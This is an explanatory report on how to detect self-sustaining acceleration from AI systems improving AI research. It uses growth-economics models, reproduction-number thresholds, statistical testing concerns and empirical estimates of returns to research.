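# How to detect self-reinforcing feedback in AI research before it dominates

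## What a feedback loop in AI research is, and what detecting it means

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes an input to its own further growth. AI research has such a loop whenever researchers use AI systems to build better ones, which can then help with the next round. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement somewhere, and that AI has done so for a long time. The open question is whether the loop can become strong enough to speed up AI progress even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

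The loop is already running. According to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, AI agents at the developers write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is roughly twice as fast as it was before.

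The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before it was put into practice. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

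The last step is the weak one. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits the loop. Whether the gains shrink or grow from one generation to the next is an empirical question.

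### One turn of the loop

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it runs the same exercise, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes. The company gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold. (The multiples depend heavily on how much slack the starting code has, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training.)

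Now suppose a model finds a smaller improvement of this kind in the code that trains the company's main models. Engineers check and merge it. The same chips can now finish a training run sooner, or train a more capable model in the same time. Researchers call this a rise in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of capability takes less computing power to reach. The company trains its next model with the improved code. That model is more capable, so researchers give it longer and vaguer tasks, and it finds some improvements that its predecessor missed, which completes one turn of the loop.

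AI can contribute to AI research in ways other than writing code. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, mentions an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than one person could have built alone.

Steps that AI doesn't speed up can also stall the loop. If AI makes half of a job instantaneous and leaves the other half alone, the whole job goes only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, and human review had become a new bottleneck.

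### Growth that speeds up, and growth that only looks as if it does

"Accelerating" can mean that a quantity adds more each year than the year before, or that its growth rate is rising. A quantity that doubles every year is accelerating only in the first sense, because its growth rate is constant. Three made-up series, all starting at 10, show the difference.

| Year | Linear: add 10 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4… |
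|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 60 | 320 | 7,200 |
| Growth in the last year | 20% | 100% | 500% |
| Shape on a logarithmic scale | flattens | straight line | bends upwards |

On a logarithmic scale, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced because equal distances represent equal multiplications. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which curves upwards only if the percentage growth rate rises. A rising percentage rate is the sense of "accelerating" that matters when people talk about AI progress. The three series are identical after one year, and with noisy real measurements they would stay hard to tell apart for some time after that.

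Some faster-than-exponential processes go further. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call the end of those two years a finite-time singularity, the date at which the equation's solution becomes infinite. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date mainly marks where the equation must have stopped applying. (Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this extreme case, which is narrower than Good's usage.)

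Curvature is hard to judge by eye on a logarithmic chart. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which looks close to a straight line on such a chart. Yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, so the slope of the line rose by nearly 80 per cent over that period.

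### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say AI research is "taking off" can mean that progress is fast, that it is accelerating, that AI is causing the acceleration, or that the acceleration would sustain itself. Each claim after the first needs more evidence than the one before it, and can be false even if the one before it is true.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's earlier estimate was that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is a bit more than tripling every year. Few technologies have improved this fast, but a constant doubling time means that growth is exponential and its rate is not increasing.

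A measure of AI progress can accelerate without AI being the cause. In Todd's revenue figures, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the growth of their combined revenue sped up as Anthropic's share increased. If one firm has revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither firm's growth rate has changed. Any index that adds up exponential trends with different growth rates will accelerate in this way, even without feedback.

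Time horizons are harder to interpret. An early 2026 analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, noted that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It linked the faster pace to developers devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share had become sizeable. The acceleration would then be real but have a cause other than feedback. There was no clear sign of that slowdown by mid-2026, when Anthropic estimated that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, or growing about eightfold a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The slowdown may be late, or something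 other than reinforcement learning, perhaps AI's own help, may now be sustaining the fast growth.

AI can also accelerate research in a way that doesn't sustain itself. Suppose an AI assistant doubles every researcher's speed and then never improves. Progress speeds up at first, but researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Each new idea then takes more work, so progress slows again. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed.

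Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate where current AI stands relative to the threshold at which a speed-up in AI research sustains itself instead of fading. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is around 9 per cent. On those numbers, AI was speeding up its own development, but not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They also think the gain per point has been rising. Both figures are too uncertain for the gap between them to be very reassuring.

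Even self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If code uses the hardware at 50 per cent efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that the stronger of the four claims do not always imply the weaker ones. In its model, progress is self-reinforcing when improvements lead to further improvements faster than the remaining problems get harder. Plenty of chips and people can produce very fast progress without crossing that threshold, and a system that has crossed it can still improve too slowly for anyone to notice the compounding. The slope of a benchmark chart is therefore weak evidence of whether a system has crossed the threshold.

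### What a test can get wrong

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the researcher keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. For time horizons, the null hypothesis might be that the doubling time has stayed at seven months and any apparent bend in the trend is measurement noise. The researcher calculates how often noise alone would produce a bend at least as large as the one in the data. If that probability is below a threshold set in advance, commonly 5 per cent, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

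This procedure can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a signal of explosive growth or feedback where there is none. With a 5 per cent limit, one test in twenty on a perfectly steady series will give a false positive, so an analyst who watches twenty independent, steady indicators has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one. A missed detection is a failure to signal a loop that has taken hold. Misses are often temporary, and a useful measure of them is the detection delay, the time between the start of the new regime and the first reliable signal of it. Reducing one kind of error increases the other, so an analyst who requires two alarming readings in a row will raise fewer false alarms but detect a real loop later.

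The choice of null hypothesis matters at least as much as the error rate. Rejecting "the growth rate is constant" shows that progress has accelerated but not why, and the two-firm example above would easily pass that test. To show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, a researcher would have to reject a different null hypothesis, roughly that progress would stop speeding up if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. No leading laboratory has tested this by holding those inputs fixed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at these laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Researchers therefore need a model to separate the loop's contribution from the effect of growing inputs, and the accuracy of their estimate depends on that model.

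### Why early detection is the hard part

A warning is most useful before the loop dominates, meaning before it contributes more to progress than all the outside inputs together, but that is also when its contribution is smallest and hardest to detect. In an invented example, people and chips raise capability by 100 points a year, while the loop at first adds 2 points a year and its contribution doubles every six months. If measurement noise hides any change smaller than 30 points, the loop's contribution becomes detectable just under two years in and exceeds that of people and chips about ten months later. If the analyst waits one quarter for a confirming reading, and the data take another quarter to reach the public, about four of those ten months remain.

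Real conditions could be better or worse than this. Burtsev's analysis suggests they are worse near the threshold, where the strength of amplification rises smoothly from zero. A system that has just crossed the threshold behaves almost exactly like one that has not, and its gains feed back only as fast as the company can develop a successor model. Toner and colleagues add that developers often use new models internally before release, so a large acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects outside until late. They also doubt that more data alone will settle the matter. The experts at their workshop disagreed about how AI research works, and people with different assumptions can interpret the same new data as support for opposite forecasts.

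No decisive experiment is available, so researchers use several kinds of evidence. Growth models show how strong the loop must be to sustain itself, and records of research spending and output allow rough estimates of how strong it is. Econometric tests for explosive growth, developed largely on financial bubbles, have a record of false alarms, as do older forecasts of runaway growth in population and technology. Productivity, wages' share of income and interest rates might change if the loop affected the wider economy or investors expected it to. Evidence from closer to the laboratories includes trends in measured AI capability, experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up individual researchers, and METR's inspection inside Anthropic.

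## Growth models and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Researchers use models from growth economics to separate the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of extra people and chips. These models describe how research effort produces progress, and economists built them decades ago to explain why countries get richer. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) added AI to them, treating it as the latest stage of an automation process that had already run for two centuries. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on self-improving AI back to that paper.

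### The research equation

The basic building block is an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency. Ȧ ("A dot") is the amount A gains per year, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most one to account for duplicated work, since twice as many people working at the same time usually find less than twice as much. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present research. Jones later explained in *Growth* (1998) that φ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if past discoveries have used up the easy ones.

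Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). If L is fixed, then as A rises, g falls when φ is below one, stays constant when φ is exactly one, and rises when φ is above one.

Earlier growth models assumed that φ equals one, which implies that the growth rate keeps rising as the number of researchers grows. Jones points out that this did not happen in the twentieth century. If φ is below one and λ equals one, the long-run growth rate of ideas is the growth rate of the research workforce divided by 1 − φ. For example, if φ is 0.5 and the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year, ideas grow by 4 per cent a year. If the workforce stops growing, growth in ideas falls towards zero.

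Steady exponential progress is therefore compatible with a φ well below one, as long as the supply of researchers and chips keeps growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors estimate that φ is well below one, and so do studies of software when they exclude AI's own contribution.

### Adding AI as a researcher

φ is an elasticity: a 1 per cent rise in A changes the flow of new improvements by φ per cent. Cunningham and colleagues keep this direct effect and add the path that runs through AI capability.

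Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the computing power for training stays fixed. AI capability rises by k per cent. Each per cent of capability raises the flow of improvements by c per cent, so this path adds c × k per cent to the flow. The direct effect adds s per cent, where s is the elasticity that Jones called φ. The total elasticity is the sum:

E = s + c · k

The growth rate is the flow of improvements divided by A, so when A rises by 1 per cent, the growth rate rises only if the flow rises by more than 1 per cent, which means E > 1. The same rule covers more complicated diagrams, as long as A is the only quantity that builds up over time. E is then calculated by multiplying the elasticities along each path from A back to new improvements and adding the products.

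As an invented example, if s is 0.3, k is 0.5 and c is 1.2, then E is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and growth fades if people and chips stop increasing. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.6, E becomes 1.1. This modest improvement in AI's usefulness is enough to make growth speed up by itself.

Complete automation of AI research would not guarantee an E above one. If AI systems do all the research, research labour equals computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, because more efficient systems allow more copies to run on the same chips. Substituting this product for L in the Jones equation gives A an exponent of φ + λ. With φ at 0.3 and λ at 0.6, fully automated research still slows down on a fixed stock of chips. Ord (2026) sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and adds that it describes a growing number of equally clever workers. Systems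 could also become cleverer, so he regards the result as something of a lower bound.

### How fast growth would run away

With outside inputs fixed and a constant E, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1). Its own percentage rate of increase is then (E − 1) × g, so a higher growth rate also rises faster. Solving this equation gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (E − 1) · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If E is above one, the denominator shrinks and reaches zero after 1/((E − 1) · g₀) years. That is the finite-time singularity.

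Suppose algorithmic efficiency initially triples every year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For E = 1.2, the solution becomes infinite after 1/(0.2 × 1.10) ≈ 4.5 years. Each cell in the table below gives the growth rate, followed in brackets by algorithmic efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 (1) | 1.10 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
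| 1 | 0.90 (2.7) | 1.10 (3.0) | 1.41 (3.5) |
| 2 | 0.76 (6.2) | 1.10 (9.0) | 1.96 (18) |
| 3 | 0.66 (13) | 1.10 (27) | 3.24 (220) |
| 4 | 0.59 (23) | 1.10 (81) | 9.17 (40,000) |

After a year, the levels are still close together, but the growth rates have already separated. The singularity is about 18 years away for E = 1.05 and less than two years away for E = 1.5, so a small error in estimating E can change the predicted date by many years.

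Ord argues that the date depends on an unrealistic assumption that each improvement feeds back instantly. In reality, someone has to build the improvement into a system and put that system to work, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds of improvement fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however strong the feedback.

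Suppose that in the E = 1.2 example the speed of research changes only twice a year, when a new model comes into use. After 4.5 years, just short of the continuous equation's singularity, algorithmic efficiency has risen about 46,000-fold, with a growth rate above 9. This is still explosive growth by any ordinary standard, but efficiency never becomes infinite. Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity, and that the power-law equations economists prefer leave out this possibility, because in them all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. For example, a measure of AI that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would never reach a singularity if that pattern continued.

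For detection, the rise in the growth rate matters more than any projected date for reaching infinity. Ord suggests measuring the generation time separately.

### Delay and the reproduction number

Burtsev builds the delay into the model from the start. His variable x is research capability, measured as the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. It grows according to

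ẋ(t) = r · f(x(t)) · e^Φ(x(t−τ))

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, which extra people, money and chips can raise. The function f falls as the remaining problems get harder. The exponential term is the boost from AI, and it depends on how capable AI was τ years ago, because it takes that long to turn an improvement in AI into a better research tool.

To find the threshold, Burtsev gives the system a small extra gain in capability, ξ, and asks whether it grows or dies away:

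ξ̇(t) = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t−τ)

The speed of progress at the time is v. The first term on the right is a drag: being further ahead means facing harder problems, and σ is the rate at which they harden. The second term is the feedback. One unit of capability would raise research productivity by a if nothing got in the way, but only a fraction χ survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The extra gain grows if the feedback outweighs the drag, which happens when

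R = χa/σ

is above one. This is the reproduction number, analogous to the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect.

The ratio R gives the same threshold as the total elasticity E. If x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ equals 1 − s and χa equals c × k, so R exceeds one exactly when E does. In the invented example, E = 0.9 corresponds to R = 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, and E = 1.1 to R = 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14.

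The fraction χ has no counterpart in Good's argument. It can be high even in a laboratory where people check every result, if they check quickly and well, and low in a fully autonomous system if most of the system's results fail evaluation or never reach the next model.

The speed v multiplies both the drag and the feedback, so it cancels out of the threshold, and more computing power can speed up progress without changing the regime. A company that doubles its chips progresses faster, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner. Below the threshold, an extra gain then fades faster. This result depends on the simplicity of the model. Burtsev notes that computing power can also alter the feedback by raising χ, strengthening AI's contribution to research or shortening the development cycle. A higher χ or a stronger contribution raises R and can therefore change the regime, whereas a shorter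 cycle doesn't move the threshold and only makes gains above it amplify faster. A laboratory that lacks enough chips to test AI-generated ideas could well see χ rise if it bought more.

Near the threshold, an extra gain grows at a yearly rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

With R = 1.14, σ = 0.7, progress at 1.10 a year and a delay of half a year, the rate is about 0.08, so an extra gain takes roughly nine years to double. The loop is already self-amplifying, but a company whose staff and chips multiply every year would have great trouble detecting it in its own results. If R is 2 instead, the doubling takes about a year and a half.

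The delay also caps the growth rate of the extra gain at ln(R)/τ, however large v becomes, so the gain can multiply by at most R per development cycle. With R = 2 and a half-year cycle, it can double at most once every six months. To go faster, a laboratory would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

### Several laboratories at once

Laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each would be below it alone, because they hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use the same tools. Suppose one unit of extra capability at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next round and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its own loop would die out in isolation. Across both laboratories the reproduction number is 1.1, so the original unit produces 1.1 units in the next round, then 1.21, then 1.33.

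For more laboratories, Burtsev puts these numbers into a matrix and replaces R with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole network's gains eventually multiply each round. He proves the threshold for a version without delay. In one of his simulations, three laboratories that are each below one on their own but share a lot take 2.8 years to get from half to four-fifths of the model's maximum capability. In another, three rival blocs that share less take about four and a half years, even though they put in 50 per cent more effort. He chose these parameters for illustration, so the direction of the result is more informative than the durations.

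Auditors inspecting a single company could therefore correctly find that its internal loop is too weak to sustain itself, even though the industry as a whole has crossed the threshold.

### Investment as a second loop

The discussion so far has treated the supply of chips as coming from outside the loop. But better AI earns money, which AI companies spend on chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model. "Output" in the model can mean a country's GDP or one firm's revenue, and they regard the single-firm version of the loop as plainly under way.

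With several quantities building up at once, the condition for acceleration becomes a sum of three contributions, which must exceed one:

- the loop through AI research, c × k/(1 − s)
- the effect of extra revenue on capability through training compute and data
- the effect of extra revenue on algorithms through computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers

In the example with E = 0.9, the research loop contributes 0.86. If the two investment channels together add 0.2, the total is 1.06 and progress accelerates, although the research loop alone would fade. The channel through training compute doesn't need better algorithms.

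Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyse such networks in general in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in their review of the macroeconomics: automating research would speed up a transformation of growth but might not cause one alone, whereas fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even by itself.

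This loop may be slower and less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calibration partly because large economic loops take longer. They also note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with investors' money, not revenue. The link from capability to chips therefore depends on investors' expectations, which can collapse while the technology is still improving.

Investment also means that anyone designing a test has to choose whether to adjust for growth in chips. The adjustment leaves out acceleration that runs through investment, but without it the test counts chips that companies would have bought anyway. Testing for self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, with chips held fixed, requires the adjustment.

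### What stops or blocks acceleration

E or R may change over time. Aghion and colleagues describe research as a set of tasks that are all essential and cannot easily replace one another, so output depends mainly on the tasks that remain slow. If AI takes over a fixed share of the tasks, the stock of ideas gets a one-time boost, but its long-run growth rate does not change as long as φ is below one. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is permanently faster but doesn't explode.

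If tasks can substitute for one another more easily, automating only part of research and production can be enough for a singularity. The same chapter shows this under a standard intermediate assumption, a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which every input keeps a constant elasticity. Charles Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong, but he credits Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. Much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion is about whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

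For Cunningham and colleagues, that something else could be human labour, if AI cannot supply research taste; computing power for experiments, if good ideas accumulate faster than anyone can test them; or data, which could limit how much capability a better algorithm yields. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), too, limits on computing power or data could slow software progress. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper, models research fields from cancer treatment to software and finds that AI's effect depends on its share of the tasks, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks (Jones 2025).

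A bottleneck can also loosen while the loop is running. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity eventually grows only as fast as the slower of two processes, the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do. If the second is slower, making AI cheaper to run would not help. Davidson and colleagues find that growth is still explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The speed at which AI takes over the remaining human tasks is decisive in all of these models, but none of them can predict it from theory.

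Ceilings on capability end acceleration differently. In Burtsev's basic scenarios, problems get harder without limit as capability x approaches its maximum, so σ rises and R falls to zero. In one of these scenarios, R rises only slightly above one and drops back below it well before capability is halfway to the maximum. Capability still reaches the halfway point in 12.9 years, compared with 24 without any AI feedback, so a brief, weak crossing of the threshold can have large, lasting effects. Even when R stays below one throughout, feedback brings the halfway point forward by more than two years.

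Ord lists several possible ceilings on capability, from the limits of present training data and of neural networks to those of intelligence itself. An explosion that starts from today's methods might stop well short of the higher ones. He also expects the growth rate to stop rising once AI has cut the generation time as far as it can. Progress would then continue exponentially at this faster rate until capability nears its ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, this would look like a straight line that bends upwards, straightens out at a steeper slope and then flattens. An observer who first looked during the steeper straight stretch would see no acceleration.

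Growth comes in spurts when AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it from 55 to 50.5, a gain of only 9 per cent. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in that procedure raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the first tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09 per cent, which lowers the total elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Growth can start again if AI learns to improve the procedure that was limiting progress.

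Finally, the feedback loop could sustain itself and still have little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If E is 1.1 but the pass-through shrinks by 0.2 per cent with every 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the total for broad capability is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Algorithms then improve ever faster while the growth of broad capability slows.

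This could happen if AI became superhuman at problems with a clear score, such as optimising code, but stayed mediocre at work that is hard to grade. Ord similarly points out that if a system's average time between failures goes to infinity, it has only reached 100 per cent reliability on the tasks in question and may still lack other abilities. The real division between the two kinds of work is less sharp, since progress on scored problems may spill over into work that is hard to grade. If the division did hold, the investment loop would weaken as well, because a company whose models improve mainly at improving models has less to sell.

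## Estimates of the loop's strength from research inputs and outputs

Researchers can't observe the elasticities in the threshold directly, so they infer them from records of what went into research (staff, money, computing power) and what came out. For AI these records are short and mostly private, so some of the best evidence comes from computer chips and chess programs.

### Splitting the threshold into measurable parts

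Leaving investment aside, the research loop sustains itself if c × k/(1 − s) is above one. The hardest of these elasticities to measure is c, the response of new improvements to AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that people, AI systems and computing power for experiments combine into one quantity, research effort, and that AI capability speeds up research only by raising it. If a 1 per cent rise in capability raises effort by h per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in effort raises the flow of improvements by λ per cent, then c equals λ × h and the condition becomes

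λ/(1 − s) × h × k > 1

The fraction λ/(1 − s) is the returns to research. Under the assumption that a unit of AI effort counts the same as a unit of human effort, researchers can estimate this fraction from the history of human research.

If progress is steady, they need only two growth rates. Write F for research effort. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, is proportional to F^λ × A^(s−1). Growing effort pushes it up at a rate of λ × g_F, while harder problems pull it down at a rate of (1 − s) × g_A. When g_A is constant these must cancel, so

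λ/(1 − s) = g_A/g_F

Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.10. The returns to research are then 1.10/1.10 = 1. If effort had to grow ninefold a year to produce the same progress, the returns would be 1.10/2.20 = 0.5.

If AI does all the research, and experiments need no extra chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. Then h × k equals one, and progress accelerates if and only if the returns to research exceed one.

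### Chips, chess and other software

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and found it falling sharply everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry is falling by about 6.8 per cent a year.

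The returns to research in chips are still high, which favours a feedback loop. A density that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. Sustaining that required the number of researchers to grow by about 6.8 per cent a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) divides productivity growth of 1.41 per cent a year by growth in research inputs of 5.15 per cent and gets 0.27. The two ratios differ almost twentyfold, although ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, in the sense that a fixed number of researchers would make ever slower progress.

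Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips have become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. The complaint about the label is fair, but it doesn't change the ratio. A more practical problem is that the ratio depends on units. Measuring chips by the square of their density would raise the returns from 5 to 10. This cancels out in the full condition, because k would halve, but the figure of 5 for chips can't simply be applied to AI.

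Software is a closer comparison. Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a chess engine that volunteers develop in the open. They measured its efficiency at 255 points between 2013 and 2024 by converting gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time. As a proxy for research effort, they used the number of test runs per day on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 2.4. When they fitted the whole research equation to the daily data, allowing for noise and sudden jumps, the estimate fell to 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

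The discrepancy arises because Stockfish was not on a steady path. With returns of 0.825, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. The rest of the 55 per cent would have to be early, easy gains and luck, such as the jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network. The fitted estimate is not significantly below one, so even in the best-documented case, returns could be above or below one.

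Erdil and colleagues had a single overall rate of progress for each of four other fields. They measured research effort by counting the people who published relevant papers, then used a Bayesian method, which starts with a very wide range of possible values and narrows it using the available data.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Returns to research, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
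| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above one, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes one. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is based on the usual doubling time for hardware and a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. This single observation is not enough to check whether the research equation fits the field.

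Eth and Davidson (2025) used such estimates to argue that full automation of AI research could plausibly set off an explosion in software alone. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), adjusts the returns for bottlenecks in computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. It estimates adjusted returns of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

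That range implies very different futures. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r is the adjusted returns and p measures how well research can be done in parallel. If p is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, and there is no ceiling, the eleventh doubling takes about 70 per cent as long as the first when r is 1.2, about 22 per cent as long when r is 3.6, and about 23 times as long when r is 0.4. Forethought describes the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

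### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Returns above one are enough for acceleration only if AI researchers can do without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above one, so additional researchers can make up for scarce computing power. If σ is below one, they are complements, and computing power limits research effort however many AI researchers a laboratory has.

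Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the threshold depends on σ. If σ is above one, fully automated research on fixed chips accelerates when the returns to research exceed one. If σ is below one, it accelerates only when s exceeds one, but if s did exceed one, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so a low σ would nearly rule out an explosion from software alone.

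They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so the change in computing power per employee should show how readily the laboratories substitute one for the other. Their estimate was 2.58, well above 1, the threshold beyond which the two count as substitutes.

But models also grew, and an experiment that could inform the design of a leading model in 2016 might be useless for one in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, which counts how many experiments of near-frontier size a laboratory could run, and got −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The conclusion about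 bottlenecks thus depends on how one defines an experiment.

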